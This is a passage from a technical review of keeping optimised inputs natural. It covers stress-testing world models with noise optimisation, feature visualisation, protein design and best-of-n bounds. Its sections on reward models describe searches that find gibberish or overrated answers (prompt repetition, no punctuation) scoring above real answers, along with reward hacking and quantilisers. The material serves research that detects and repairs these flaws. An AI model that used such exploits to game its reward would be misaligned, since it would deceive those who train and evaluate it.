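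To measure C, they show the video to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and ask whether a described event occurs, such as "Is the coffee bean spilled?". The score is the log-odds of the answer:

C = log P(yes) − log P(no).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 1%, the score is about −4.6, and at even odds it is 0. The log-odds also give a more useful gradient than the probability. At 1%, the slope of the probability is only about a hundredth of the slope of the log-odds, so a search on the probability would hardly move when the event looks unlikely, as it does at the start of most searches.

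Three penalties keep the noise typical:

L_norm = (‖z‖ − √D)²

L_iso = ‖S − I‖² / k

L_spec = the variance of the average power across frequency bins.

S is the covariance matrix of blocks of k entries from the randomly shuffled vector, much as in DNO. L_iso sums the squared errors in all entries of S and averages over many shuffles. L_spec is small when the spectrum is flat. If the vector's norm differs from √D by more than 3, the algorithm also rescales the vector to norm √D.

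Of the three penalties, only L_spec depends directly on the positions of the noise entries. But it measures spatial frequencies within each slice of the noise, so it isn't designed to detect correlations over time, which is a notable gap for a video model. If all 25 frames of a driving video started from the same noise, the three penalties would be only slightly higher than for ordinary noise.

Seo and colleagues' analysis shows that L_iso also needs many more blocks than there are entries per block. Their driving model has 921,600 noise entries, which they divide into 4,800 blocks of 192. Their manipulation model has 57,600, divided into only 240 blocks of 240. With so few blocks, the covariance error of genuine noise is about as large as the identity matrix, so the penalty mostly measures sampling error.

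The search also stays close to its starting point. The published algorithm limits each gradient to length 1 and uses a step size of 1, so 20 steps move the driving noise by at most about 20, while two independent draws are about 1,358 apart. Seo and colleagues therefore call the method a local refinement. But even such a short move can make the noise atypical. If the move were spread evenly across all entries, it would raise each one by about 0.02, which would put their mean 20 standard errors from zero.

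### Skipping the denoising steps

The world models take 50 denoising steps per video, and an exact gradient has to pass back through all of them. Each step from noise level τ multiplies the gradient by a matrix of the form

a_τ·I + b_τ·J_τ,

where a_τ and b_τ are known numbers and J_τ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's noise estimate. Computing J_τ's effect is the expensive part. Seo and colleagues use an observation by Ahn and co-authors that J_τ is roughly diagonal and often close to a multiple of the identity. If every J_τ were exactly such a multiple, the product of all 50 matrices would be one number β times the identity, and so

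∇_z C ≈ β·∇_V C.

The search then uses the gradient at each point of the compressed finished video as the gradient at the same point of the noise. The step size absorbs the unknown β. The search still has to generate a video at every step, but it differentiates only through the vision-language model.

On the driving model, the exact gradient needs more memory than an 80 GB graphics processor has. On the manipulation model, Seo and colleagues could compute both the exact gradient and the approximate one, and only the approximate one raised the score. They suspect that the exact gradient vanishes or loses precision over 50 steps. The comparison shows that the approximation is useful, but not that it is accurate, because the exact gradient it should match apparently failed. The approximation also adds the spatial pattern of the video's gradient directly to the noise, which makes a penalty on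 spatial patterns more necessary.

Even with the shortcut, 20 steps on the driving model take about half an hour.

### A toy car with known odds

With real robots, nobody knows every outcome that could have followed a given plan. Seo and colleagues therefore built a small simulation in which they could estimate the possible outcomes. A car moves at 1 m/s and receives a steering command every 0.05 seconds. Each time, there is a 20% chance that it steers the wrong way. It fails if it enters a circle of radius 0.25 m. They trained a video world model on 4,000 random drives, with 1,024 noise entries for each predicted frame. They then ran ten optimisation steps using exact gradients.

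Each of 5,000 test plans was run 10,000 times in the true simulation and labelled dangerous if any run failed. "Possible" therefore means roughly "happens at least once in 10,000 runs". Ten wrong turns in a row are possible in principle but occur about once in ten million attempts, so a plan that fails only then is almost certainly labelled safe.

StressDream detected most of the dangerous plans and raised few false alarms. Sampling ten random videos also raised few false alarms but missed many dangerous plans. Without the penalties, the search reported failures for many safe plans. Classifier guidance, which adds the gradient during denoising instead of changing the starting noise, also raised many false alarms.

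Seo and colleagues then removed the penalties one at a time. The table shows the log-probability of the noise's squared norm, the errors in covariance and spectrum, and a measure of how far the generated frames lie from the training frames. For the last measure, another network maps each frame to noise, and frames count as more unusual when their noise has a larger squared norm.

| Method | Norm (higher is more typical) | Covariance error | Spectral error | Distance of frames from training data |
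|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | −7.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 167.1 |
| StressDream | −6.3 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 171.7 |
| Without the norm penalty | −31.7 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 206.1 |
| Without the covariance penalty | −5.6 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 187.3 |
| Without the spectral penalty | −6.3 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 172.2 |
| Without any penalty | −717.6 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 696.6 |
| Classifier guidance | −7.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 194.5 |

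The norm penalty mattered most, followed by the covariance penalty. Removing the spectral penalty barely changed the frames. That may not hold for full-size video, where each frame has far more room for spatial patterns, but Seo and colleagues do not report this comparison for the larger models.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the norm penalty alone. A vector within 3 of the shell can't score below about −14 in the first column, so the runs that scored −31.7 and −717.6 must have lacked the rescaling step as well as the penalty.

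Testing the starting noise also misses changes made later in the process. Classifier guidance starts from ordinary noise, but its frames are further from the training data than StressDream's because it intervenes after that point.

### Driving videos

For driving, Seo and colleagues steered Vista, a model that generates 2.5 seconds of video from a front camera. They first fine-tuned it on recordings that included collisions. The test set had 100 scenes with a described event, such as a pedestrian crossing or a vehicle merging, and 200 scenes just before a collision. Separate AI judges, whose scores the search did not optimise, rated how well each video matched the description and how realistic it looked.

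StressDream's videos matched the described events better than the best of an equal number of random videos. Removing the penalties worsened both the match and the quality. It also worsened scores on three other measures, which test whether objects, depth and appearance stay stable from frame to frame. Even with the penalties, quality declined somewhat in the later steps, so they slowed the drift but did not stop it.

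In one example, the target was a shrinking distance to the vehicle in front. Without the penalties, distorted vehicle shapes slid backwards down the road, whereas with them the vehicle stayed where it was and the camera car approached it.

StressDream also seems to find rare events more efficiently than sampling does. On five scenes with rare events, 20 optimisation steps gave a better match than the best of 40 random videos, though five scenes are very few.

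### Spilled beans and a better policy

The manipulation experiments used *Ctrl-World*, a world model that generates several camera views of a robot arm at once. The six tasks included stacking blocks, pulling a knife out from under a spoon, and moving an open bag of coffee beans. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 to 250 human-operated runs per task, both successes and failures. They then gave it the starting images and actions of 100 other runs that had failed in reality, and people judged whether the generated videos showed a failure.

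Recall, the share of real failures that also appeared in the videos, rose from 54% with unsteered generation to 94% with StressDream. Recall alone can't show that the predictions are good, because a method that always predicted failure would reach 100%. StressDream also predicted failure for some runs that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that these aren't necessarily false alarms, since a risky action can succeed by luck. This is reasonable, but it means that nobody can count the false alarms here as they could with the toy car.

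A few controls suggest that the method doesn't simply produce failures on demand. It made beans spill from an open coffee bag but not from a closed one, and it didn't spill sticky candies from an open bag.

The final experiment tested whether the predictions could improve a real policy. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, on 40 successful demonstrations per task. One version weighted all demonstrations equally. The other gave a tenth of the normal weight to any demonstration that StressDream could turn into a failure. Over 20 attempts per task, the first version succeeded 39% of the time and the second 71%, and the second did better on every task.

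A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The world model was trained on failed runs that the equally weighted policy never used, so some of the gain may come from this extra information. Seo and colleagues also don't report results with weights taken from unsteered videos or from videos steered without the penalties. The result is therefore better evidence for the whole procedure than for the typical-noise constraint.

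### Plausible to the model

In all these tests, "plausible" means that the world model could have generated the video from ordinary noise. The model may be wrong about the world, either by showing physically impossible events or by never showing events that really happen.

Seo and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with a version of Vista that had not been trained on collisions. When they steered it towards a crash, its videos matched the description less well than random videos from the collision-trained version. They take this as evidence that StressDream only finds outcomes the model supports. But real cars can collide even if the model's training data contained no collisions, so an engineer relying on the version without collision training would wrongly conclude that the plan was safe.

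The details are less realistic. In one example, the other vehicle vanished just before the impact. The search produced this impossible video even though it kept its noise penalties. No test of the noise could have caught the fault, because it lies in how the model turns noise into video.

The correlation that Yang reports is only limited reassurance, because it concerns average success rates over ordinary samples. A stress test deliberately looks for rare events, for which the model usually has the least training data. *robust visuomotor policy learning in uncertain world models* therefore pairs StressDream with a separate detector for unreliable predictions. StressDream handles chance variation among the outcomes that the model predicts are possible, while the detector flags situations that the model hasn't learned.

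StressDream also doesn't estimate how likely a failure is. Typical noise vectors all have nearly the same density, so density can't distinguish noise that leads to a one-in-three spill from noise that leads to a one-in-a-million spill. Adaptive stress testing does rank failures by likelihood. To estimate frequency with StressDream, engineers would have to sample many ordinary videos, which the search was supposed to avoid. A min-max planner that ignores frequency may reject a good plan because of one very rare accident.

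The score itself can also mislead. Seo and colleagues report that it sometimes rises without any meaningful change in the video.

### Choosing the robot's own noise

Many robot policies are themselves diffusion models, which turn noise into movements. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) optimises this noise to make the robot succeed. The noise selects among the robot's own possible actions, whereas in StressDream it stands for chance events outside the robot's control.

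Their method, DSRL, leaves the policy unchanged and trains a second, smaller network to pick the noise based on the current situation. This network learns by reinforcement learning, so it needs no gradient through the policy. The constraint is much simpler than StressDream's and requires only that every noise entry lie between −b and b. Larger values were rare in training, so the policy may behave unreliably on them.

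On a real robot arm, DSRL raised success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10 after about 40 practice attempts. Applied to π0, a predecessor of π0.5, it raised success at switching on a toaster from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20, and at putting a spoon on a plate from 15 in 20 to 19 in 20.

Limiting each entry doesn't make the whole vector typical, since the box contains atypical vectors such as the zero vector. In one simulated task with π0, Wagenmaker and colleagues set b = 1 and chose 32 noise values at a time. Only about five in a million genuine draws of 32 values would fit in that box. They repeated the same 32 values for all 50 time steps of the planned movement, which genuine noise would never do. The success rate still rose from about 20% to nearly 100%.

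So atypical noise isn't always harmful. A loose constraint was enough for the method partly because its reward came from the task itself, not from a learned model that could score a failure as a success. If strange noise produced a useless movement, the robot failed and the network learned to avoid that noise.

This protection is weaker when the network learns only from old recordings, because it then relies on a learned estimate of how good each action is. Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that the policy protects against errors in this estimate because it turns any noise into an action like those in its training data. But "any noise" contradicts their reason for the box, and they recommend a tighter box for this case, with b between 0.5 and 1.5, compared with 1 to 3 for live practice. They tuned b separately for each task.

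A robot that stays close to learned behaviour can't learn a movement that the original policy never produces. Wagenmaker and colleagues warn that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few options, and they have no way to tell in advance whether it will. In their ten tests on old recordings, the original policy almost never succeeded. DSRL raised success from 0% to 88% on one task and from 0% to 53% on another, but success stayed at 0% on two others. *OGPO* (2026) describes a stronger variant that draws several noise vectors, keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and also trains the network to imitate its past successes.

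## How are optimised images, text and designs kept natural?

There is no known formula for the distribution of photographs, English prose or working proteins, as there is for Gaussian noise, so anyone who optimises them directly has to estimate from examples what is normal. Most methods either compare a few statistics of the optimised input with those of real examples or train a second model on the examples. Another approach corrects the reward model instead of restricting the input.

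### Why gradient ascent on pixels produces static

The oldest examples come from feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron to learn what it responds to. The activation takes the place of the reward. In *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. This raises the activation but fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that never occur in photographs.

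Part of the cause is that many image networks use strided convolutions, which move a small window across the image more than one pixel at a time. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel falls inside two windows and the rest fall inside one. Each pixel's gradient adds up the contributions from all the windows that contain it, so the gradient tends to be larger on alternate pixels, and each step of gradient ascent adds a faint grid to the image. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation but say they don't fully understand the patterns.

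In photographs, the amplitude of each wave component is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so most of the energy is in broad shapes. A flat spectrum, which is right for noise, would therefore be wrong for an image.

The simplest remedy is therefore to penalise squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in a fine pattern. The penalty also damages real detail because it favours blurred edges. A sharp edge of height 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but the same edge spread over ten pixels adds only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Blurring the image after every step has the same drawback.

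Another remedy is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions then activates the neuron only some of the time, whereas a dog's ear still looks like an ear after moving three pixels.

One can also change the search without adding a penalty. Olah and colleagues write the image as a sum of waves, where each wave's coefficient is a weight w times a value that they optimise. The weight is larger at low frequencies. It scales both the gradient for that value and the resulting change in the image, so plain gradient ascent changes each wave at a rate proportional to w². If w is inversely proportional to frequency, a wave with 100 times the frequency changes 10,000 times more slowly for the same gradient. This is preconditioning, as in the method that projects the reward gradient for noise. It slows the growth of fine patterns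 but doesn't prevent it if the gradient keeps pointing in the same direction.

### Searching through a generator

A stronger constraint is to let a trained generator produce the image. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) optimised the generator's input, instead of the pixels, to activate chosen neurons in CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The resulting images were much easier to recognise. Noise optimisation with diffusion models works the same way, but uses a better generator and maximises a reward model's score instead of a neuron's activation.

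The generator creates a new problem for people who study networks, though not for those who only want a good picture. If the optimised image shows a dog on grass, the grass may be there because the neuron responds to it or because the generator usually puts dogs on grass. Olah and colleagues warn that learned priors give the most realistic images but make it unclear what came from the network under study.

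### Keeping the magnitudes and optimising the phases

Fel, Boissin and colleagues wanted to produce realistic images without a generator. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), they found that the frequency weights no longer worked on large modern networks. Images optimised for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than photographs in the standard ImageNet dataset.

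Their method, MACO, removes the optimiser's control over that energy. MACO sets the magnitude r of every wave in the image to its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases φ, which determine where the peaks fall:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. This halves the number of values to optimise and needs no penalty weight. It also fixes the sum of the squared pixel values, so the optimiser can't raise the activation by increasing the contrast. Fel and colleagues chose the phases because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

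Six classifiers labelled 500 images optimised for each of three other networks. They assigned MACO's images to the intended class 48–97% of the time, compared with 20–64% for the weighted Fourier method, and MACO did better in all 18 combinations of network and classifier. This test works like a held-out reward. MACO improved the distance from real photographs (FID, where lower is better) much less, from 250 to 231 on one network and from 318 to 313 on another.

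They also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. People who had seen MACO's images did better than those who had seen images from the weighted Fourier method. The weighted Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images.

However, the fixed magnitudes don't explain all of this. MACO also adds random noise and crops the image at random before each step, and it makes the parts that received little gradient transparent. Fel and colleagues removed these components one after another:

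| Method | Distance from photographs of the class | FID | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| Without transparency | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| Also without random crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| Also without added noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Weighted Fourier method | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Weighted Fourier method without random changes | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Without random changes to the image, MACO's fixed magnitudes made little difference. Its FID was slightly worse than the weighted Fourier method's, and its activation was about as high. With random changes, MACO was better on every measure. Optimising the phases alone evidently leaves enough freedom to exploit the network, and the random changes remove much of that freedom. The table also shows the usual trade-off, with the most strongly activating images being the least natural.

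*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes MACO as generally considered the best method for visualising both whole classes and inner neurons, but notes that on modern networks it still tends to repeat a motif across the picture. MACO's constraint on the spectrum does little to prevent this. It rules out copies at regular intervals, which would concentrate the energy in a few frequencies, but irregularly scattered copies can have almost the same average spectrum as one copy.

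VITAL therefore compares the network's activations for the image with those for real photographs. In each channel of a few layers, it sorts the activations from all positions and penalises the squared difference from the photographs' sorted activations. If a photograph of a dog strongly activates a face detector in one place and the optimised image does so in twenty, the image's second- to twentieth-highest activations will exceed the photograph's. Sorting discards the positions, so the comparison can't show whether the parts are arranged correctly. Görgün and colleagues report that all the methods, including theirs, have difficulty with complex layouts.

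VITAL takes about 40 seconds per image, compared with 23–28 seconds for MACO. It reproduces the features of photographs that already activate the neuron, rather than maximising the neuron's activation. This is useful for explaining a network but would not find an image much better than the examples. People who want higher-scoring images therefore search with diffusion generators, while feature visualisation still relies on methods without a generator, such as MACO and VITAL.

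### Meaningless text with high scores

Reward models for text can fail in the same way as image classifiers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring strings outside natural language. The search needed only the reward model's scores. It produced fragments of words, code and several languages that were clearly not answers.

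The main target was a reward model based on Llama that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. On 100 prompts, GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. The meaningless strings averaged 33.6 in one version of the search and 43.8 in another. In the second version, all 800 strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. On a reward model based on Qwen, similar strings averaged 16.9 and 14.8, compared with 8.1 for GPT-5's answers.

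Random strings scored badly, averaging −3.4 on the Llama model, and none beat GPT-5. The reward model correctly gives low scores to almost all gibberish, so testing it on random strings would have made it look safe. The search succeeded because it could look for the rare gibberish that scores well.

### What a fluency constraint measures

Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched without any penalty for unnatural text. The usual penalty comes from a language model, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The log-probability of a whole text y is the sum

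log p(y) = Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_(t−1)),

and a fluency constraint maximises r(y) + λ·log p(y).

Such a penalty should easily exclude gibberish, but the λ required depends on whether the penalty uses the total log-probability or the average per token. Suppose that each token in a string of 2,000 has a log-probability 5 nats lower than in ordinary text, which makes the total 10,000 nats lower. The best strings on the Llama model scored about 26 more than GPT-5's answers, so a penalty on the total outweighs that advantage at any λ above 0.0026. If the penalty uses the average instead, λ has to exceed about 5.

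The average also hides short stretches of nonsense. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that a 70-billion-parameter reward model could give high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. If a 500-token answer contains 20 nonsense tokens with a surprisal of 10 nats each, and its other tokens have a surprisal of 2 nats each, the nonsense raises the average only from 2 to 2.32 nats, which is well within the range of normal writing. Checking the text in short blocks would reveal the nonsense.

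Putting too much weight on likelihood is also harmful, because the most probable text isn't typical text. A likelihood penalty shrinks noise towards zero for the same reason. Maximising total log-likelihood favours short answers, since every additional token lowers the total. Maximising the average per token favours repetition, because a language model that has seen the same sentence several times in a row predicts the next copy with near certainty. One can instead require the average log-likelihood per token to be close to that of ordinary text.

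Developers training a language model against a reward model usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as with image generators. The penalty is higher for text that is improbable under the original model. It also rises when the trained model concentrates on a few answers, so the model doesn't learn to produce only the single most probable text.

Even a perfect fluency constraint would not exclude text that reads well but is overrated by the reward model. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that reward models favour overlong or flattering answers, and that AI judges can give high marks to an answer because it contains a stock phrase such as "Solution". A fluent, flattering answer is probable under any language model trained on human writing, so no choice of λ would exclude it without also excluding good answers.

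A second trained network estimates how probable a text is, and it also makes errors, so a long enough search may find text that both networks overrate.

### Protein designs close to the training data

Biologists face the same problem when they design proteins. Measuring a property such as fluorescence in the laboratory is slow, so they train a network to predict it from the amino-acid sequence and then search for sequences with high predictions. The network acts as their reward model, but its predictions are unreliable for sequences far from the measured ones, and the sequence with the highest prediction may not even fold.

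Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, keep the search near the predictor's training data. They first train a generative model on those sequences, which gives a prior p(x). They then sample from the prior under the condition S that the property exceeds a target:

p(x | S) = P(S | x)·p(x) / P(S).

P(S | x) is the predictor's probability that design x meets the target, and P(S) is the average of that probability over the prior. Since P(S | x) can't exceed 1, conditioning on the target makes no design more than 1/P(S) times as likely as it was under the prior. If one ordinary design in 10,000 meets the target, a design that the prior produces once in a trillion draws will appear at most once in 100 million, however highly the predictor rates it. This protection weakens as the target becomes more ambitious, because P(S) shrinks. Best-of-n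 gives similar protection.

For an interesting target, P(S) is far too small for direct sampling. The method, CbAS, therefore starts with an easy target, fits a second generative model q to the designs that meet it, samples from q, and raises the target. At each round t it weights every sampled design by

(p(x) / q(x)) · P(S_t | x),

where S_t is the current target. A design that q produces often but the prior produces rarely gets a low weight, which pulls the search back towards the training data.

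Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS against seven other methods on real fluorescence data, using a separate statistical model to simulate the true fluorescence. They trained the predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data, so every method had to extrapolate. The three methods without a prior produced sequences whose predicted fluorescence was high but whose simulated fluorescence was not. CbAS reached the highest simulated fluorescence.

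A frozen generator can also play the role of the prior, as in the protein-structure test by Shin and colleagues.

### A predictor that is pessimistic elsewhere

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, change the predictor and leave out the generative model. During training they repeatedly run gradient ascent on the unfinished predictor f, starting from known designs, to find inputs that it may be overrating. They then minimise

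½·(average of (f(x) − y)² over the data) + α·(average of f over the inputs found − average of f over the data).

The first term fits the measured values y. The second lowers the predictions for the inputs that gradient ascent found and raises them for the real designs, and α sets how strongly it does so. Trabucco and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that if α is large enough, the average prediction for the inputs found is no higher than their true average value.

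The proof covers only the region that gradient ascent reached in training. Training uses 50 steps of gradient ascent and the final search also stops after 50, so the method still restricts the input as well as correcting the predictor.

The method averaged 0.985 across seven design problems, including a fluorescent protein, two kinds of DNA sequence, superconductors and robot bodies, with scores scaled to make the tasks comparable. The next best approach, gradient ascent on the average of several ordinary predictors, averaged 0.852.

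The gain came mostly from the robot tasks. For a four-legged robot, ordinary gradient ascent found a body that scored 0.293, while the best one in the data scored 0.565. For the fluorescent protein, designs found with ordinary and pessimistic predictors both scored 0.864, compared with 0.789 for the best protein in the data. On one of the DNA tasks, the pessimistic predictor did slightly worse than the ordinary one (0.945 against 0.977). Pessimism seems to help when ordinary predictors mislead the search badly, and to make little difference otherwise.

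The protein result is also weak evidence about real proteins. For this task and two others, the "true" score came from another trained model, which may also make errors on unusual designs. Each method's score was the score of the best of its 128 designs. This measure suits a laboratory that can test 128 candidates, but it reveals little about how many would fail.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

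Off-distribution inputs that a reward model overrates are also useful training data, provided that someone labels them correctly. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method around this, called ReQueST. It trains a model of how a robot's or vehicle's surroundings respond to its actions, uses that model to invent sequences of behaviour τ, and asks a person whether each step is good, neutral or unsafe. It chooses the sequences by solving

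maximise J(τ) + λ·log p(τ),

where p is the trained model's probability of the sequence. J measures how useful the person's answer would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn. They look for behaviour on which several reward models disagree, behaviour with a high predicted reward, behaviour with a low predicted reward, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. High-reward sequences are a direct test for reward hacking, because any that the person rejects is a case of it.

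The term λ·log p(τ) keeps the sequences realistic, and its best weight depended on the task. In a car-racing game with the same training and test conditions, Reddy and colleagues got the best results by allowing only sequences that the trained model predicted. In handwritten digit recognition, where the initial data contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, a moderate weight worked best.

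In a simple navigation task, putting no weight on realism worked best. The agent began training far from a trap but began the test right next to it. Realistic sequences from the training start rarely reached the trap, so the reward model learned about it only from unrealistic ones. Trained on these, the model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the final agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods, which asked only about behaviour that occurred in training, produced agents that failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to favour unrealistic sequences, so the result is better evidence that such sequences can help than of how much they usually help.

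The labels in these experiments came from programs that were always correct, but a real person may not know how to label an impossible scene. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) later used human contractors for both the demonstrations and the labels, in a 3D game about collecting objects. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

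### Training on the reward model's own mistakes

Bukharin and colleagues apply a similar idea to text, without human labels. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to find answers that the target reward model R₁ overrates. A second reward model, R₂, stands in for human judgement. For each answer y, the language model receives

R₁(y) − λ·R₂(y) if R₁(y) is above the average for ordinary answers, and R₁(y) − C otherwise.

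C is meant to make the second case always worse than the first. With λ around 10, the search strongly favours answers with very low R₂ scores. The threshold keeps the R₁ score high, and no attack succeeded without it.

The Adv-RM paper attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to compare each answer the attack found with one that the reward model had scored lower. An attack counted as successful if the people preferred the lower-scored answer. The middle columns compare Adv-RM with training a language model against the reward model for too long.

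| Reward model | Adv-RM | Training too long | An overrated kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Nonsense inside a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | No punctuation |

Each figure is based on about 50 answers. AI judges were less consistent. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one confirmed 71% of the attacks and another only 24%, possibly because the same answers misled it.

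To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each overrated answer with an ordinary one and label the ordinary answer as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before reward hacking set in. In a simulation with a known true reward, however, peak quality was only slightly higher than with an ordinary reward model, so the repair mainly made it less important to stop training at the right moment.

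It also tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, which the paper attributes to the overrated answers being too similar to each other.

A side experiment with Adv-RM bears on the common alternative of subtracting a penalty wherever two reward models disagree. Disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the answers that Adv-RM found. Large disagreement is therefore a good sign that something is wrong, but penalising small disagreements mostly adds noise to the reward.

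### Repairing the reward model or restricting the input

An advantage of restricting the input is that it doesn't require knowing the reward model's mistakes in advance. A fluency constraint with a sensible weight would exclude both the strings that Zhang and colleagues found and those that nobody has found yet. Repairing the reward model works only if it learns a general rule from the corrected examples. The Llama reward model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are around 10^10,460 possible strings of 2,048 tokens, and a thousand examples can include only a tiny fraction of them.

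Adv-RM searches among answers that a language model would write, and its repaired models resisted further attacks of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues searched outside that space and attacked different reward models, so their results don't show whether an Adv-RM repair would have held against their strings. They propose adversarial training on those strings as future work. An Adv-RM repair also can't correct a mistake that R₁ and R₂ share, because the search doesn't target shared mistakes.

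Repairing the reward model works better than constraining its inputs when the mistakes are close to normal inputs. An answer without punctuation is only slightly unusual, and a fluency constraint strict enough to exclude it would also exclude many good answers. Training on a few hundred labelled pairs can lower its score without affecting the good answers. But the labels have to be right. Adv-RM treats every answer it selects as bad, but for two of the three reward models, people disagreed with that label in roughly a fifth of cases. If the training pairs contain a similar share of errors, the repair also teaches the reward model to reject some good answers.

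CbAS and pessimistic predictors can both be too cautious when the goal is a new design. A protein much brighter than any known one may well be unlike the training data, so CbAS would rarely propose it and a pessimistic predictor would probably underrate it. To address this, laboratories can measure some of the unfamiliar candidates and add the results to the training data. This extends the region where the predictor is reliable, so the search can safely go further in the next round.

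## What can no distribution constraint prevent?

A distribution constraint can limit how often optimisation produces errors, but only relative to how often the original system already produced them. Call the original distribution of outputs p and the optimised one q. Suppose that q is nowhere more than C times as dense as p, and that a share ε of ordinary outputs are errors, such as bad images that the reward model overrates. Summing over the errors gives

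error rate under q = Σ q(x) ≤ C · Σ p(x) = Cε.

The argument holds whatever the reward model's errors look like and whatever causes them, but the protection is useful only if Cε is small.

### How far best-of-n is safe

For best-of-n, C is at most n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability of each output. Let F(x) be the chance that an ordinary sample scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, F(x) − F⁻(x) is just p(x), and best-of-n returns x with probability

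F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ ≤ n · (F(x) − F⁻(x)) = n · p(x).

If one ordinary sample in 10,000 is an error, the highest-scoring of 100 samples is an error at most 1% of the time. With 10,000 samples, this bound rises to 100% and guarantees nothing. The true rate could be as high as 63% if every error outscores every good output.

Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original distribution as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very improbable, as with images.

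For n = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats. That divergence alone does not rule out an error rate of 47%, because KL divergence limits the average logarithm of the density ratio, not its maximum. Two methods with the same KL divergence can therefore offer very different protection.

Repeated selection also weakens the bound, because the factors from each selection multiply. Generating 20 complete images in 25 steps each and keeping the best takes 500 network evaluations and gives C = 20. Keeping the best of 20 candidates at each of the 25 steps takes the same number of evaluations, but C can then be as large as 20²⁵, or about 3 × 10³².

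Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the same bound to design cautious AI agents called "quantilisers". A quantiliser ranks its possible actions by an imperfect score and picks one at random from a top fraction. If that fraction is 10%, C = 10. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the quantiliser's expected cost is then at most ten times that of choosing an ordinary action.

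Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Agents that simply maximised the flawed score exploited it in all three, and the quantilisers did better than them on the true objective. But a quantiliser substantially outperformed plain imitation of the demonstrations only on the hopping robot. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied. That guarantee limits the damage from a flawed score but doesn't ensure any improvement.

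Someone also has to know ε. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this as an open question for quantilisers. Testing gives a partial answer: if N ordinary samples contain no errors, ε is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To keep the error rate of best-of-10,000 below 1%, people would need to check about three million samples and find no errors.

### Why one optimised vector has no bound

A gradient search returns a single noise vector, so the density ratio and the KL divergence are both infinite. Carey draws the same conclusion for actions chosen from a continuum, including those chosen by maximising a weighted sum of a score and a measure of normality. Noise optimisation with a Gaussianity penalty has this form.

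Running many searches from random starts doesn't restore the bound, because nothing keeps the density of their results within a known factor of the Gaussian density. If the search brings neighbouring starting vectors 0.1% closer together in every direction along FLUX's noise shell, the density of the results there rises by a factor of about 10²⁸.

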